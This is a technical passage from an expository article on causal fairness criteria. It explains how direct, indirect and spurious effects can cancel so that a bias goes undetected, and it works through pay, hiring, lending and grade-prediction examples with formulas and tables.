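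The splits into direct, indirect and spurious effects meet both conditions. The total effect can be split into a direct and an indirect part at every level, from the whole population to one individual. In the pay example, these parts are 1 and −1, although the total is 0. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies the three-part split of the total variation to language models.

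Plečko and Bareinboim regard this as only a preliminary version of the problem. They also require that the parts be as powerful as possible, so that they miss fewer effects, and that they be identifiable from the available data. The more powerful measures are harder to identify because they need stronger causal assumptions.

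## How can a zero hide a real effect?

The total effect of an attribute can be zero because its effects along two routes cancel within each person, or because gains for some people cancel losses for others. It can also be zero when a disparity comes from something the attribute does not influence.

### Two routes that cancel within one person

Plečko and Bareinboim's pay example is set at a start-up that means to pay for performance. It is the earlier model of performance (W) and salary (Y) with α = 1, λ = −1 and β = 1:

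$$
\begin{aligned}
W &= -X + U_W\\
Y &= X + W + U_Y
\end{aligned}
$$

Performance and salary are both measured relative to a baseline, so a negative salary is one below the baseline. The background factors U_W and U_Y are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. The −X in the first equation means men perform worse by 1, and the X in the second represents the executive's bias.

A woman with U_W = 2 and U_Y = 0 has a performance of 2 and earns 2. If she had been a man, her performance would have been 1, the bias would have added 1, and she would again have earned 2. If the executive had treated her as a man but her performance had stayed at 2, she would have earned 3. The direct effect is therefore 3 − 2 = 1, the indirect effect is 2 − 3 = −1, and the total effect is 0.

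These figures are the same for every employee, so the pay system satisfies even the unit-level version of counterfactual fairness. It also satisfies demographic parity, because substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = U_W + U_Y, which does not contain X, so men and women have the same distribution of salaries.

But a male colleague whose performance is also 2 earns 3 on average, while she earns 2. Anyone who used the firm's records to compare men and women with the same performance would see this gap. If the executive overcame the bias, women would still earn 0 on average, but men would earn −1. The firm would then fail both tests it now passes.

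The condition for cancellation in the pay model, α + λβ = 0, extends to linear models with several mediators. If the attribute changes mediator j by λ_j, and each unit of that mediator changes the outcome by β_j, the total effect is zero when

$$
\alpha + \sum_j \lambda_j \beta_j = 0.
$$

If the mediators also influence one another, one multiplies the coefficients along each route from the attribute to the outcome and adds up the products.

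The sum can be zero even if α is zero. Suppose another firm has no bias but pays for experience as well as performance. Men perform worse by 1 and have one more year of experience, and the firm pays 1 per unit of performance and 1 per year of experience. The indirect effect is then −1 + 1 = 0 for every employee, although gender influences salary through both mediators. The indirect effect is an admissible measure because it is always zero when the indirect mechanism is absent, but here it is zero even though the mechanism is present. An analyst would have to separate the two mediators to detect the mechanism.

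Effects that only partly cancel can also mislead. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* reports one set of reference results in which the direct, indirect and spurious effects have magnitudes of 5.39, 4.49 and 1.44 points. These add up to 11.32, but the total gap is only 8.44, so some effects must offset others.

Some zeros reflect a real lack of effect. When Kusner and colleagues changed students' sex in their law school model, a predictor that used every variable gave almost the same predictions as before. To find out why, they looked at the fitted coefficients, which were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women for earlier grades, and 1.1 for both on the entrance test. Sex therefore had little influence on either score, which explains why it had little effect on the predictions through those scores. The predictor also used sex directly, so a full explanation would need that coefficient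 too.

### Is the pay example a fair test?

Silva objects that counterfactual fairness was meant for predictors, and the pay example contains none. He works out that a designer who wanted to predict these salaries fairly would use U_W, the best predictor that gender does not influence. Since W = −X + U_W, U_W equals X + W, which is the executive's formula without the random term. Silva argues that a formula is not discriminatory just because it contains gender. The fair insurance price in the red car example also contained race.

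The algebra is the same, since the gender term removes gender's contribution to performance just as the race term removed race's contribution to car colour. But the mediators differ. A taste for red cars matters to the insurer only as a sign of aggressive driving, whereas performance is what the start-up says it pays for. The extra term could therefore be seen as a correction in the insurance case and a bias in the start-up case. The total effect is zero in both, so it doesn't show which description is right.

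Silva also points out that counterfactual fairness need not concern the total effect. In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues give a path-dependent version, in which the modeller decides which routes are unfair. Variables that are not on an unfair route keep their recorded values when the attribute changes. If only the direct route is unfair, the woman's performance stays at 2 and her salary rises from 2 to 3, so the pay system fails the test. This version detects the bias, but it measures the effect along one route instead of the total effect.

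### Gains and losses that cancel across people

The same start-up had earlier chosen whom to hire. In Plečko and Bareinboim's model of its decisions, X is again gender, Z is 1 for older applicants and 0 for younger ones, and W is 1 for the 30% of applicants who have a PhD. The chance of getting a job is

$$
P(Y = 1 \mid X, Z, W) = \tfrac{1}{5}(X + Z - 2XZ) + \tfrac{1}{6}W.
$$

The first bracket is 1 for young men and older women, and 0 for young women and older men. The firm thus gives the first two groups an advantage of 20 percentage points. A PhD adds about 17 points, or 5 points on average, since 30% of applicants have one. The hiring rates are:

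| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Younger** | 5% | 25% |
| **Older** | 25% | 5% |

Gender does not influence who has a PhD in this model, so its whole effect is direct. If the firm treated every applicant as a man instead of as a woman, the younger applicants would gain 20 points and the older ones would lose 20. Half of the applicants are young, so the natural direct effect is

$$
0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times (-20) = 0.
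$$

The equation uses gender, and an admissible measure of the direct effect is still zero.

Looking only at women changes the result. A hidden background factor makes some applicants more likely to be both male and older, so about 59% of the women are young and 41% are older. The direct effect is 20 points for younger applicants and −20 for older ones, so the average among women is 0.59 × 20 − 0.41 × 20, or about 3.5 points. (Plečko and Bareinboim print 3.6.) Among men, most of whom are older, it is about −3.5 points. On average, applicants of each sex would have had a better chance as the other sex.

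Comparing hiring rates by gender or by age alone would not have raised suspicion. The firm hires about 13% of both women and men, and about 13% of both younger and older applicants, so it satisfies demographic parity for gender and for age. But the hiring rates for the four combinations of gender and age range from 5% to 25%.

*Fair Enough?* (Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for race and gender. A system may treat men and women equally, and black and white people equally, but still treat black women much worse than white men. Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering". Broad categories can also hide such differences. People under 30 may do as well as people over 60, while those aged 20 to 25 do much worse than those aged 60 to 65. Checking every combination would solve the problem in principle, but the number of combinations grows exponentially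 with the number of attributes, leaving fewer people in each.

The population-level version of counterfactual fairness would detect the start-up's bias, because it compares people with the same recorded age and education. If the firm had not recorded age, the 20-point gains and losses could again offset each other.

### A coin that hides every individual effect

Sometimes no division of the records helps. Let C be the result of a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with gender, and let

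$$
Y = X \oplus C.
$$

The symbol ⊕ stands for "exclusive or", so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and C is 1. The firm hires all the men and rejects all the women when C is 0, and does the reverse when C is 1. Every applicant would have had the opposite result if they had been the other gender.

The direct effect is 1 for half of the applicants and −1 for the other half. The firm hires 50% of men and 50% of women, and the same rates hold within any group defined by recorded features unrelated to the coin. A firm that ignored gender and hired by coin toss would produce the same records. Even an experiment that randomly assigned male and female names to applications would find no difference in hiring rates.

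The earlier example, in which one manager hired only men and the other only women, is a realistic version of this model. The coin decides which manager reads the file. If the firm recorded the manager's name, the pattern would be obvious, because the effect would be 100 points for one manager and −100 for the other.

Kusner and colleagues anticipate the reply that an average of zero probably doesn't hide such balancing. They call this reply "just a counterfactual claim in disguise" because it is about what would have happened to each individual. But their own formula also gives zero for the coin. Silva accepts that two predictions can have the same distribution while differing for each person, though he calls such cases "essentially useless scenarios". His example is an algorithm that uses one source of random numbers for women and another for men, for no apparent reason.

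Silva's view is reasonable for an algorithm, because its designer controls where the randomness comes from and can inspect the code. Kusner and colleagues also doubt that adding this kind of random noise would be unfair. Silva's view is much less convincing for the two managers, because the coin represents a prejudice that an auditor would want to find.

### Power

All of the direct effects in the hiring model are admissible, but some of them detect the bias and others do not. Plečko and Bareinboim compare such measures by their power. Suppose μ₁ and μ₂ are admissible for the same mechanism. Then μ₂ is more powerful than μ₁ if

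$$
\mu_2(M) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu_1(M) = 0 \quad \text{for every model } M \text{ in } \Omega.
$$

In other words, μ₂ detects every effect that μ₁ detects, and it may detect others.

The direct effects can be ordered in this way because they are all averages of the same individual differences:

$$
\text{direct effect given } E = \sum_u \left[\, y_{x_1, W_{x_0}}(u) - y_{x_0}(u) \,\right] P(u \mid E).
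$$

E is what the analyst specifies about the people in the average. It may be nothing at all, their gender, their age, a longer list of features or their exact identity. An effect for a large group is a weighted average of the effects for the smaller groups within it. If all the smaller groups have an effect of zero, the large group must too, but the reverse does not follow. The table goes from the least to the most powerful measure and gives the direct effects in percentage points:

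| People in each average | Hiring model | Coin model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |
| People of the same gender | 3.5 or −3.5 | 0 |
| People of the same age group | 20 or −20 | 0 |
| People with the same recorded features | 20 or −20 | 0 |
| One individual | 100, 0 or −100 | 100 or −100 |

(The coin model has no age variable, but adding one that was unrelated to the coin would give an effect of zero in each age group.)

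Age comes below gender in this table, even though neither group contains the other, because the standard fairness model assumes that gender and hiring have no unmeasured common causes once age is known. Younger women and younger men therefore have the same average direct effect, and so do older women and older men. This makes the effect among women an average of the effects for the two age groups. Without this assumption, one would have to divide people by both age and gender to be sure of a more powerful measure.

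The ordering applies only if the effect is zero in every group at a given level. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a firm gives men an advantage of 10 points unless they have at least 20 years of education. The average direct effect is about 9 points. In court, the firm argues that it mainly cares about highly educated applicants and does not discriminate among them. This is true, but fewer than one applicant in ten has that much education, and the zero effect in this group is no evidence about the effect in other groups.

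Even the most powerful direct measure can miss a direct mechanism. Take again the country where every man has a certain certificate and no woman does, but suppose that the firm now hires only men with the certificate:

$$
W = X, \qquad Y = XW.
$$

The direct effect compares how people would fare as women with how they would fare if the firm treated them as men but they had the certificates they would have had as women. In the second case nobody would have a certificate, so nobody would get a job. Nobody would get a job as a woman either, so the direct effect is zero for every individual, even though the hiring equation uses gender. The use of gender shows up in the reverse comparison, which starts from people as men. If the firm treated them as women but they kept the certificates they would have had as men, they would all lose their jobs.

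More powerful measures do not help with the pay example, because the total effect is zero for each employee as well as on average, so one has to measure the effect along each route separately. The hiring model has only one active route, and there one has to measure the effect separately for different people. Plečko and Bareinboim represent these two steps as the axes of their "explainability plane", one for mechanisms and one for populations.

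### A gap that the attribute does not cause

The remaining kind of zero involves no cancellation. Suppose a bank approves 80% of loan applications from the north of a city and 30% of those from the south, and takes no account of race. For historical reasons, 70% of white applicants and 30% of black applicants live in the north. The approval rates are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{white applicants:}\quad & 0.7 \times 80\% + 0.3 \times 30\% = 65\%\\
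\text{black applicants:}\quad & 0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 30\% = 45\%
\end{aligned}
$$

This is a simple case of redlining. If the district is a confounder, the bank is like the earlier university that preferred applicants from cities. Changing an applicant's race would not change where they live, so the total effect is zero for everyone and the whole 20-point gap is spurious.

In the teacher example from Makhlouf and colleagues, a spurious effect offset a real total effect and left no gap between the groups. Here the spurious effect has no total effect to offset, so anyone who compares approval rates can see the gap.

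This result depends on treating the district as a confounder. In their policing example, Kusner and colleagues instead treat race as an influence on where people live, because housing is segregated. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) also places "redlining attributes" on an indirect route from the protected attribute to the decision. If race influences the district in the bank's model, changing a black applicant's race to white raises the chance of living in the north from 30% to 70%. The chance of a loan rises from 45% to 65%, and this 20-point difference now counts as an indirect effect. The bank therefore fails the test, even though its rule and records have not changed.

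Which model is better depends on what the variable records. A person's race may well affect where a landlord will let them live as an adult. It seems less likely to affect where they were born, which Rho and colleagues use as their example of a confounder. But the race of a person's parents could have affected both.

### Protecting the ancestors of an attribute

In a causal diagram, the ancestors of a variable are its causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. The criterion that Kusner and colleagues propose allows a predictor to use an ancestor of the protected attribute if the ancestor is not itself protected. If this seems wrong, they say, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, and one should typically expect the protected set to include the ancestors of its members. For example, if race is protected and a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, the mother's race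 should be protected too.

Suppose that each of the bank's applicants has the same race as their mother, and that the mother's race influenced where the family settled. If only the applicant's race is protected, changing it does not change the district, and the total effect is zero. If the mother's race is also protected, changing both raises a black applicant's chance of living in the north from 30% to 70%, and their chance of getting a loan by 20 percentage points. The bank then fails the fairness test, because the spurious effect has become an effect of the protected set.

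Plečko and Bareinboim object that this would require analysts to measure all of the ancestors, which is rarely possible. They found that race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, and that gender is associated with age and race in the Adult data. All four associations are statistically significant (p < 0.001), but neither dataset contains a variable that could explain them. A bank would have a similar problem if its files did not mention applicants' parents.

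Protecting the ancestors of a protected attribute raises difficulties besides measurement. Plečko and Bareinboim mention China's one-child policy, which mainly affected cities and shifted the sex ratio there towards men. Protecting the ancestors of gender would then mean protecting exposure to a population policy, which few people would consider a protected attribute. Some associations also arise without a common cause. COMPAS covers only people who have come into contact with the courts, so race and age can be associated in the data if both affect who has that contact.

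Silva replies that counterfactual fairness never required the protected set to include ancestors. He says the passage came from a discussion with reviewers of an earlier submission, and he takes responsibility for its confusing wording. He says it was only an example of how causal thinking might lead someone to reconsider what to protect. That choice is a value judgement made before the criterion is applied.

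The original text supports him, since it says "typically" and explicitly allows predictors to use unprotected ancestors. But his reply does not remove the gap. The bank's analysts probably lack the data they would need to protect the ancestors, and if they protect only race, the bank passes while approving 65% of white applicants and 45% of black ones.

They could also treat the district itself as a protected attribute, since they have it on record. Silva allows for this, saying that modellers may add variables that are not ancestors. *Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) similarly treats characteristics of a zip code as sensitive attributes alongside those of the individual. If the district were protected, the bank would fail, because moving an applicant from the south to the north raises the chance of a loan from 30% to 80%. However, a lender that had to meet this test could not let its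 decisions depend on location at all, even for a good reason such as flood risk.

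## Which other fairness definitions have the same weakness?

Most of the main alternatives to counterfactual fairness also combine several mechanisms in one number, although some of them detect biases that it misses.

### Demographic parity and total effects

Demographic parity requires the total variation to be zero. As the two universities with the same gap showed, this measure is inadmissible for all three mechanisms. A gap close to zero can also mislead. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give a hypothetical example in which the protected attribute is a past conviction, which some US states forbid employers to hold against applicants. The firm's hiring rates are:

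| | Conviction | No conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 6% | 20% |
| **Women** | 1% | 5% |

A conviction lowers the chance of being hired for both men and women. But 99% of the men in the data have one, compared with 1% of the women, so a comparison by conviction is almost entirely a comparison of men with women. The firm hires 5.95% of people with a conviction and 5.15% of people without one. If everyone had a conviction, it would hire 3.5%, and if nobody had one, it would hire 12.5%. The firm's preference for men creates a spurious effect that hides the 9-point penalty for a conviction.

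The total effect leaves out confounding, so it would reveal this penalty. But Plečko and Bareinboim show that even as an average it is inadmissible for the direct and indirect mechanisms. The two universities are an example, since the total effect is also 14 points in both. Neither has a spurious mechanism, so the total effect is inadmissible for that mechanism too. Looking only at women, or only at applicants of one age, does not help, because the total effect still adds the direct and indirect effects together.

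### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012. It requires that similar people have similar chances of a good outcome. As Plečko and Bareinboim restate it, the condition is

$$
|P(y \mid x, z, w) - P(y \mid x', z', w')| \le d\big((x, z, w), (x', z', w')\big)
$$

for every pair of people. The metric d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, and someone has to choose it. If d ignores the protected attribute, a man and a woman with the same recorded features are at distance zero. Their chances must then be equal:

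$$
P(y \mid x_1, z, w) - P(y \mid x_0, z, w) = 0.
$$

This same-features comparison is admissible for the direct mechanism under the standard fairness model. In that model, no unmeasured factor links the outcome to the other variables, so once the confounders and mediators are fixed, gender can affect the outcome only through the outcome's own equation. If that equation does not use gender, the difference is zero. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that the comparison is more powerful than the natural direct effect and the direct effects by gender or by age.

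Unlike counterfactual fairness, individual fairness detects the bias in the pay example, because men there earn more than women with the same performance. It would still not detect the unfairness of letting a coin flip decide which gender the firm hires.

### Two companies outside the standard fairness model

The guarantee depends on the causal diagram, which the definition itself never mentions. Plečko and Bareinboim demonstrate this with two companies that score job applicants. X is gender, Z is the result of an aptitude test and Y is the overall score. An unrecorded factor A, which they interpret as age, has the same value as gender for every applicant, so X = A. The equations are

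$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Company A:}\quad & Z = U_Z, \qquad\; Y = X - A + Z + U_Y\\
\text{Company B:}\quad & Z = A + P, \quad\; Y = P + U_Y
\end{aligned}
$$

where P is how well the applicant prepared, which is also unrecorded. The metric is the difference between two test results, and the condition now applies to average scores.

Company A adds a point for being male and takes one off for the age factor. These always cancel out for real applicants, so men and women with the same test result have the same average score, and the company passes. But if an applicant's gender changed and nothing else did, the score would change by 1, which is the direct effect.

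Company B scores applicants only on preparation, so its direct effect is zero. But the age factor adds a point to every man's test result, so a man with a result of 3 prepared to a level of 2, while a woman with the same result prepared to a level of 3. The man's overall score is therefore 1 lower on average, and the company fails the fairness definition.

Both companies break the assumptions of the standard fairness model. In company A, an unmeasured factor affects both gender and the score, and in company B, one affects both the test and the score. The same-features comparison misses an effect in company A and gives a false alarm in company B, and the false alarm makes it inadmissible outside the model. Counterfactual fairness would give the right answer for both, since the total effect is 1 in company A and 0 in company B. In practice, nobody could find company A's bias by comparing applicants,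 because gender and the age factor always match in the data.

### The added condition on groups

Individual fairness permits a large gap between groups whose features differ. The university in the department model treats men and women in the same department alike, but its overall admission rate is 14 points higher for men. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a condition on the optimal transport distance. This is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that women would have to move to have the same distribution of features as men. In the department model it is 0.2 if d counts a change of department as 1, because 20% of women would have to move from the arts to the sciences. If individual fairness holds, the total variation cannot exceed a constant multiple of this distance.

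The cost is inadmissible for the indirect and spurious mechanisms, as Plečko and Bareinboim prove. The gender model confirms this, since its cost is also 0.2 although it has neither mechanism. A cost of zero can also conceal both mechanisms, as their example of a firm that hires accountants shows:

- Women do better than men of the same age on an accountancy test, by 1 point.
- Older candidates also do better, by 1 point per unit of age.
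- Women who apply are younger than the men by 1 unit on average, because they tend to leave the profession earlier.

The chance of getting a job depends only on the test score. It is 50% for a score of 0, 73% for 1 and 88% for 2. An outside authority chooses the difference in test scores as the metric.

The firm satisfies individual fairness, because candidates with similar scores have similar chances. Women's advantage on the test exactly offsets their lower age, so men and women have the same distribution of scores. The transport cost is zero, and the firm hires about 72% of each group. If the men had been women of the same age, it would have hired about 87% of them. The indirect effect thus favours women by about 15 points, and the spurious effect favours men by the same amount. (Plečko and Bareinboim print 14 for both.)

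The authority could expose the difference in age by adding age to the metric. But if the metric covers every confounder and mediator, a cost of zero means that these features are unrelated to the attribute, and individual fairness then makes the outcome unrelated to it too. The university in the department model would pass only if men and women chose the sciences equally often. Plečko and Bareinboim object that this does not allow for business necessity, a US legal defence for practices that have unequal results but serve a real need of the job.

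### Choosing which paths count

Path-specific definitions allow some effects to be justified, because they count only effects along paths that someone has judged unfair. Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as an effect along disallowed paths, and which paths are disallowed depends on the case. A fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants, so a path from gender through the test to the hiring decision could be fair for one job and unfair for the other. Their method sets limits on the path-specific effect and looks for the distribution closest to the real one that stays within those limits. They call this distribution a "fair world".

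Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to individuals. A decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person's attribute been different along the unfair paths only. In the notation of *PC-Fairness* (2019), adapted to the symbols used here, the effect to measure is

$$
P(\hat y_{x_1 \mid \pi,\; x_0 \mid \bar\pi} \mid o) - P(\hat y_{x_0} \mid o),
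$$

where π is the set of chosen paths, π̄ is all the other paths and o is the evidence about the person. If π contains only the direct path, this is a direct effect and is admissible for the direct mechanism. If π contains every path, the definition becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. For any set in between, a non-zero effect proves that at least one of the chosen paths is active but not which one.

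Chiappa and Gillam's own linear model has two mediators. The attribute affects the outcome directly by α and changes the first mediator by λ. A unit of the first mediator changes the outcome by β₁ and the second mediator by κ, and a unit of the second mediator changes the outcome by β₂. If the direct path and every path through the first mediator are unfair, the path-specific effect is

$$
\alpha + \lambda\beta_1 + \lambda\kappa\beta_2.
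$$

With α = 1, λ = −1, κ = 1 and β₁ = β₂ = ½, this is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, even though all three unfair paths are active.

Their correction does not solve this problem. It recomputes a person's mediators and outcome with the attribute set to a baseline value along the unfair links. In a linear model, this amounts to subtracting the path-specific effect from the prediction. So if that effect is zero because its parts offset each other, the correction changes nothing. In the pay example, if both routes were unfair, the correction would leave every salary unchanged.

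Some methods make effects cancel on purpose. Chiappa and Gillam discuss a constraint, which they trace to Kilbertus and colleagues, that sets α = 0 and β₁ = −κβ₂, so the two paths through the first mediator cancel for any value of λ. Chiappa and Gillam object that the prediction then loses all the information in that mediator, including the part unrelated to the attribute.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) defines a stricter criterion, "causal statistical parity", which requires the direct, indirect and spurious effects to each be zero unless business necessity justifies them. This prevents a direct effect from offsetting an indirect one. But two mediators can still offset each other within the indirect effect, as they did at the firm that paid for both performance and experience.

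### Gaps in error rates

Other definitions compare mistakes instead of decisions. Equalised odds requires a classifier to have the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. Unequal error rates became a prominent issue when the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS more often wrongly classed African-American than white defendants as likely to reoffend.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim show that the cause of such a gap cannot be determined from the gap alone. They imagine data in which race, a confounder and the number of earlier convictions always have the same value, 0 or 1. One classifier uses only race, another only earlier convictions and a third only the confounder. All three have a gap in false positives of 100 points, but a different mechanism produces it in each, so the gap is inadmissible for all three.

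Their solution resembles the three-part split of the total variation, but it considers only people with the same true outcome y. Let F be the classifier's inputs other than race. With every part for the change from x0 to x1, the split is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{direct} &= P(\hat y_{x_1, F_{x_0,y}} \mid x_0, y) - P(\hat y \mid x_0, y)\\
\text{indirect} &= P(\hat y_{x_1, y} \mid x_0, y) - P(\hat y_{x_1, F_{x_0,y}} \mid x_0, y)\\
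\text{spurious} &= P(\hat y \mid x_1, y) - P(\hat y_{x_1, y} \mid x_0, y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The parts add up to the gap, and equalised odds requires only their sum to be zero. The direct part is zero if the classifier does not use race, and the indirect part is zero if race influences none of its other inputs.

The spurious part is harder to interpret, because selecting people by their true outcome can create associations. Suppose race and age are unrelated in the population, but both influence rearrest. Among people whom the police did not rearrest, race and age will then usually be related. A classifier that uses age can have a non-zero spurious part for this reason alone. Zhang and Bareinboim's guarantee therefore refers to a modified diagram that includes the associations that the selection creates.

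### False alarms in mediation analysis

Statisticians who study mediation have found a similar problem. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes a "sharp null criterion", which requires a measure of indirect effects to be zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect. The criterion has the same form as admissibility, but it concerns effects on individuals rather than whether a variable appears in an equation. The natural indirect effect meets the criterion.

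The "portion eliminated" has a different weakness, since it can be nonzero even when there is no indirect mechanism. It is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect at some fixed value of the mediator. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, regardless of gender, and a firm hires every man with a degree and no one else. The total effect of gender on hiring is 50 percentage points. If everyone had a degree, the effect would be 100 points, so the portion eliminated is −50 points. But there is no indirect mechanism, because gender does not influence who has a degree.

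Miles mainly criticises the randomised interventional indirect effect, which became popular because it needs weaker assumptions than the natural indirect effect. It gives each person a mediator value drawn at random from those that similar people would have had as men or as women, rather than the value that the person would have had.

In a hiring example, half of the applicants would get a degree only if they were men, but they apply for jobs where the firm ignores degrees. The other half have a 50% chance of a degree whatever their gender, and the firm hires them exactly when they have one. Nobody's job depends on gender's influence on their degree. But 75% of all applicants would have degrees if they were men, compared with 25% if they were women. If applicants receive degrees at random at these two rates, the second half's hiring rate is 75% at the male rate and 25% at the female rate.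 The measure therefore gives an overall indirect effect of 25 percentage points.

In this example, an analyst could remove the false alarm by considering the two kinds of job separately. In Miles's counterexample, this remedy fails because the treatment affects the variable that separates the two kinds of people. The measure can then come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction even though no individual has an indirect effect.

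VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen had anticipated such cases and called them "extremely unusual", because they occur only if the mediator changes for one group of people and matters for an entirely different group. Miles replies that ruling them out requires an additional assumption. Even if we assume some overlap between the two groups, the measure can have the wrong sign when every individual effect has the same sign.

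The measure can still be useful for policy, because it can suggest that changing the mediator would help. In the hiring example, if women received degrees at random at the men's rate, 75% of those in the second half would have one instead of 50%, and the hiring rate for all women would rise by 12.5 points. The measure gives 25 points because its baseline is the hiring rate if women received degrees at random at the women's rate, rather than the actual hiring rate. Plečko and Bareinboim's criterion would not count this result as a false alarm, because gender appears in the equation for degrees and degrees appear in the equation for hiring. The result is a false alarm only if it is taken as evidence that some individual lost a job because of gender's effect on their degree.

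The table lists the mechanisms for which each measure is admissible.

| Measure | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation (demographic parity) | No | No | No |
| Total effect, on average or within a group | No | No | No |
| Same-features comparison (individual fairness) | Under the standard fairness model | No | No |
| Optimal transport cost | No | No | No |
| Effect along a chosen set of paths | If the set is only the direct path | If the set leaves out the direct path | No |
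| Error-rate gap (equalised odds) | No | No | No |
| Direct part of the error-rate gap | Yes | No | No |
| Indirect part of the error-rate gap | No | Yes | No |
| Spurious part of the error-rate gap | No | No | Only in the modified diagram |
| Portion eliminated | No | No | No |
| Randomised interventional indirect effect | No | For equations, but not for individuals | No |

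## Is exact cancellation an accident, or does training produce it?

The zero in the pay example looks contrived because the executive's bias had to offset women's advantage in performance exactly. Even a tiny change to either one would have made the total effect non-zero.

### The case for ignoring cancellation

The total effect in the pay model is α + λβ, which is zero only when α = −λβ. Each combination of the three coefficients is a point in three-dimensional space, and the combinations that satisfy this equation form a curved surface, which has no volume. If the coefficients vary freely, the probability of exact cancellation is therefore zero. *Causal Discovery in Linear Latent Variable Models Subject to Measurement Error* (2022) proves a similar result for larger linear models whose coefficients come independently from continuous distributions.

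This argument matters in causal discovery, which infers causal diagrams from data. Researchers usually assume faithfulness, which means that variables are statistically independent only where the causal diagram implies it. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls this assumption the typical foundation of two large families of methods, and *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) gives the zero-volume argument as the usual justification for faithfulness. If faithfulness holds, a zero total effect means there are no effects to cancel.

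When the faithfulness assumption fails, data can mislead. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) retells an example that Hesslow published in 1976. Contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, pill use and thrombosis are statistically independent. The data then look as they would if the pill and thrombosis each influenced pregnancy and had no other connection, so no test on these three variables can tell the two cases apart.

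The objection is strong against an effect of exactly zero when an executive sets salaries without regard to any fairness measure, but weaker against an effect near zero. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that finite samples call for a stricter assumption, which also rules out correlations close to zero, and that violations of this assumption take up volume in the space of possible coefficients. If each coefficient in the pay model is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, about 5% of models have a total effect between −0.05 and 0.05, and in roughly two fifths of those the direct effect is larger than 0.25 in size. An auditor with a small sample could easily mistake such a total effect for zero.

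The zero-volume argument also counts against explaining a zero total effect by saying that neither effect exists. Neither effect exists only if α is zero and either λ or β is zero. These combinations form two lines on the surface, and a line has no area. So if the coefficients vary freely, nearly every model with a zero total effect contains effects that cancel. Faithfulness is plausible only if there is a real chance that an arrow is missing, for example because the firm never learns an applicant's gender.

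Most importantly, the argument assumes that nothing adjusts one coefficient to match the others. A thermostat makes such an adjustment by having the boiler burn more fuel in cold weather, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor temperature, although the weather and the boiler both affect it. Training a predictor to satisfy a fairness constraint is a similar adjustment.

### A predictor that offsets by design

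Suppose a university wants to use a test score, W, to predict applicants' grades. Let X be 1 for members of a group that mostly attends poor schools and 0 for everyone else, and let

$$
W = gX + U, \qquad g = -10.
$$

Belonging to the group costs each applicant 10 points. U is the score the applicant would have had outside the group. The university can make its predictor counterfactually fair by subtracting the group's effect:

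$$
\hat Y = W - gX = W + 10X.
$$

Take an applicant with U = 70:

1. With X = 0 throughout, the score is 70 and the prediction is 70.
2. With X = 1 in the predictor only, the score stays at 70 and the prediction is 80.
3. With X = 1 in both equations, the score is 60 and the prediction is 70.

The direct effect is −g, or 10 points, and the indirect effect is g, or −10 points. Neither depends on U, so both are the same for everyone, and the total effect is zero for every applicant. This doesn't require a coincidence, because the university would add 7.3 points if the group's disadvantage were 7.3 points.

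The university could also ignore the test and use only variables that group membership does not influence. Both approaches satisfy counterfactual fairness, but only the second leaves no direct or indirect effect:

| Predictor | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, W | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Corrected score, W + 10X | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Only variables that X does not influence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

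Training favours the corrected score because it is more accurate. Let the true grade be Y = αX + βW + U_Y, with independent background factors, and consider predictors that consist of a constant plus aX + bW. Counterfactual fairness requires a + gb = 0, so every fair predictor has the form

$$
b\,(W - gX) = bU
$$

plus the constant. The squared error is smallest when b = β, whatever the value of α. The best fair predictor therefore has a direct effect of −gβ and an indirect effect of gβ. To have neither, it would need b = 0, which means discarding the test. The result is the same with confounders if the predictor can use them too.

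The zero-volume argument now implies that we should expect exact cancellation. If g and β vary freely, both are nonzero with probability one, so the best linear predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness has offsetting effects. This is true even if α = 0. Group membership then has no direct effect on grades, but the fairness constraint gives it a direct effect on the predictions.

Offsets can also arise without any fairness constraint, as in the ordinary regression of the red car example. Race does not affect accidents there, so any remaining dependence on race would only add error. When race does affect the outcome, as in the policing example from Kusner and colleagues, ordinary regression reproduces that effect and the designer has to remove it.

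The corrected score is numerically equal to U, which group membership does not influence, but the university has no record of U and has to calculate it from the score and group membership. If it lists the result as an input called "adjusted ability", both effects through that input will appear to be zero, because the offset now occurs in the calculation of that input. An auditor would have to trace the input back to the original records to find the offset.

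### Three levels of construction

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair predictor, in order of how much they assume.

Level 1 uses only recorded variables that the attribute does not influence. This rules out direct and indirect effects, although a spurious effect may remain. However, few such variables may exist when the attribute is something like race or sex.

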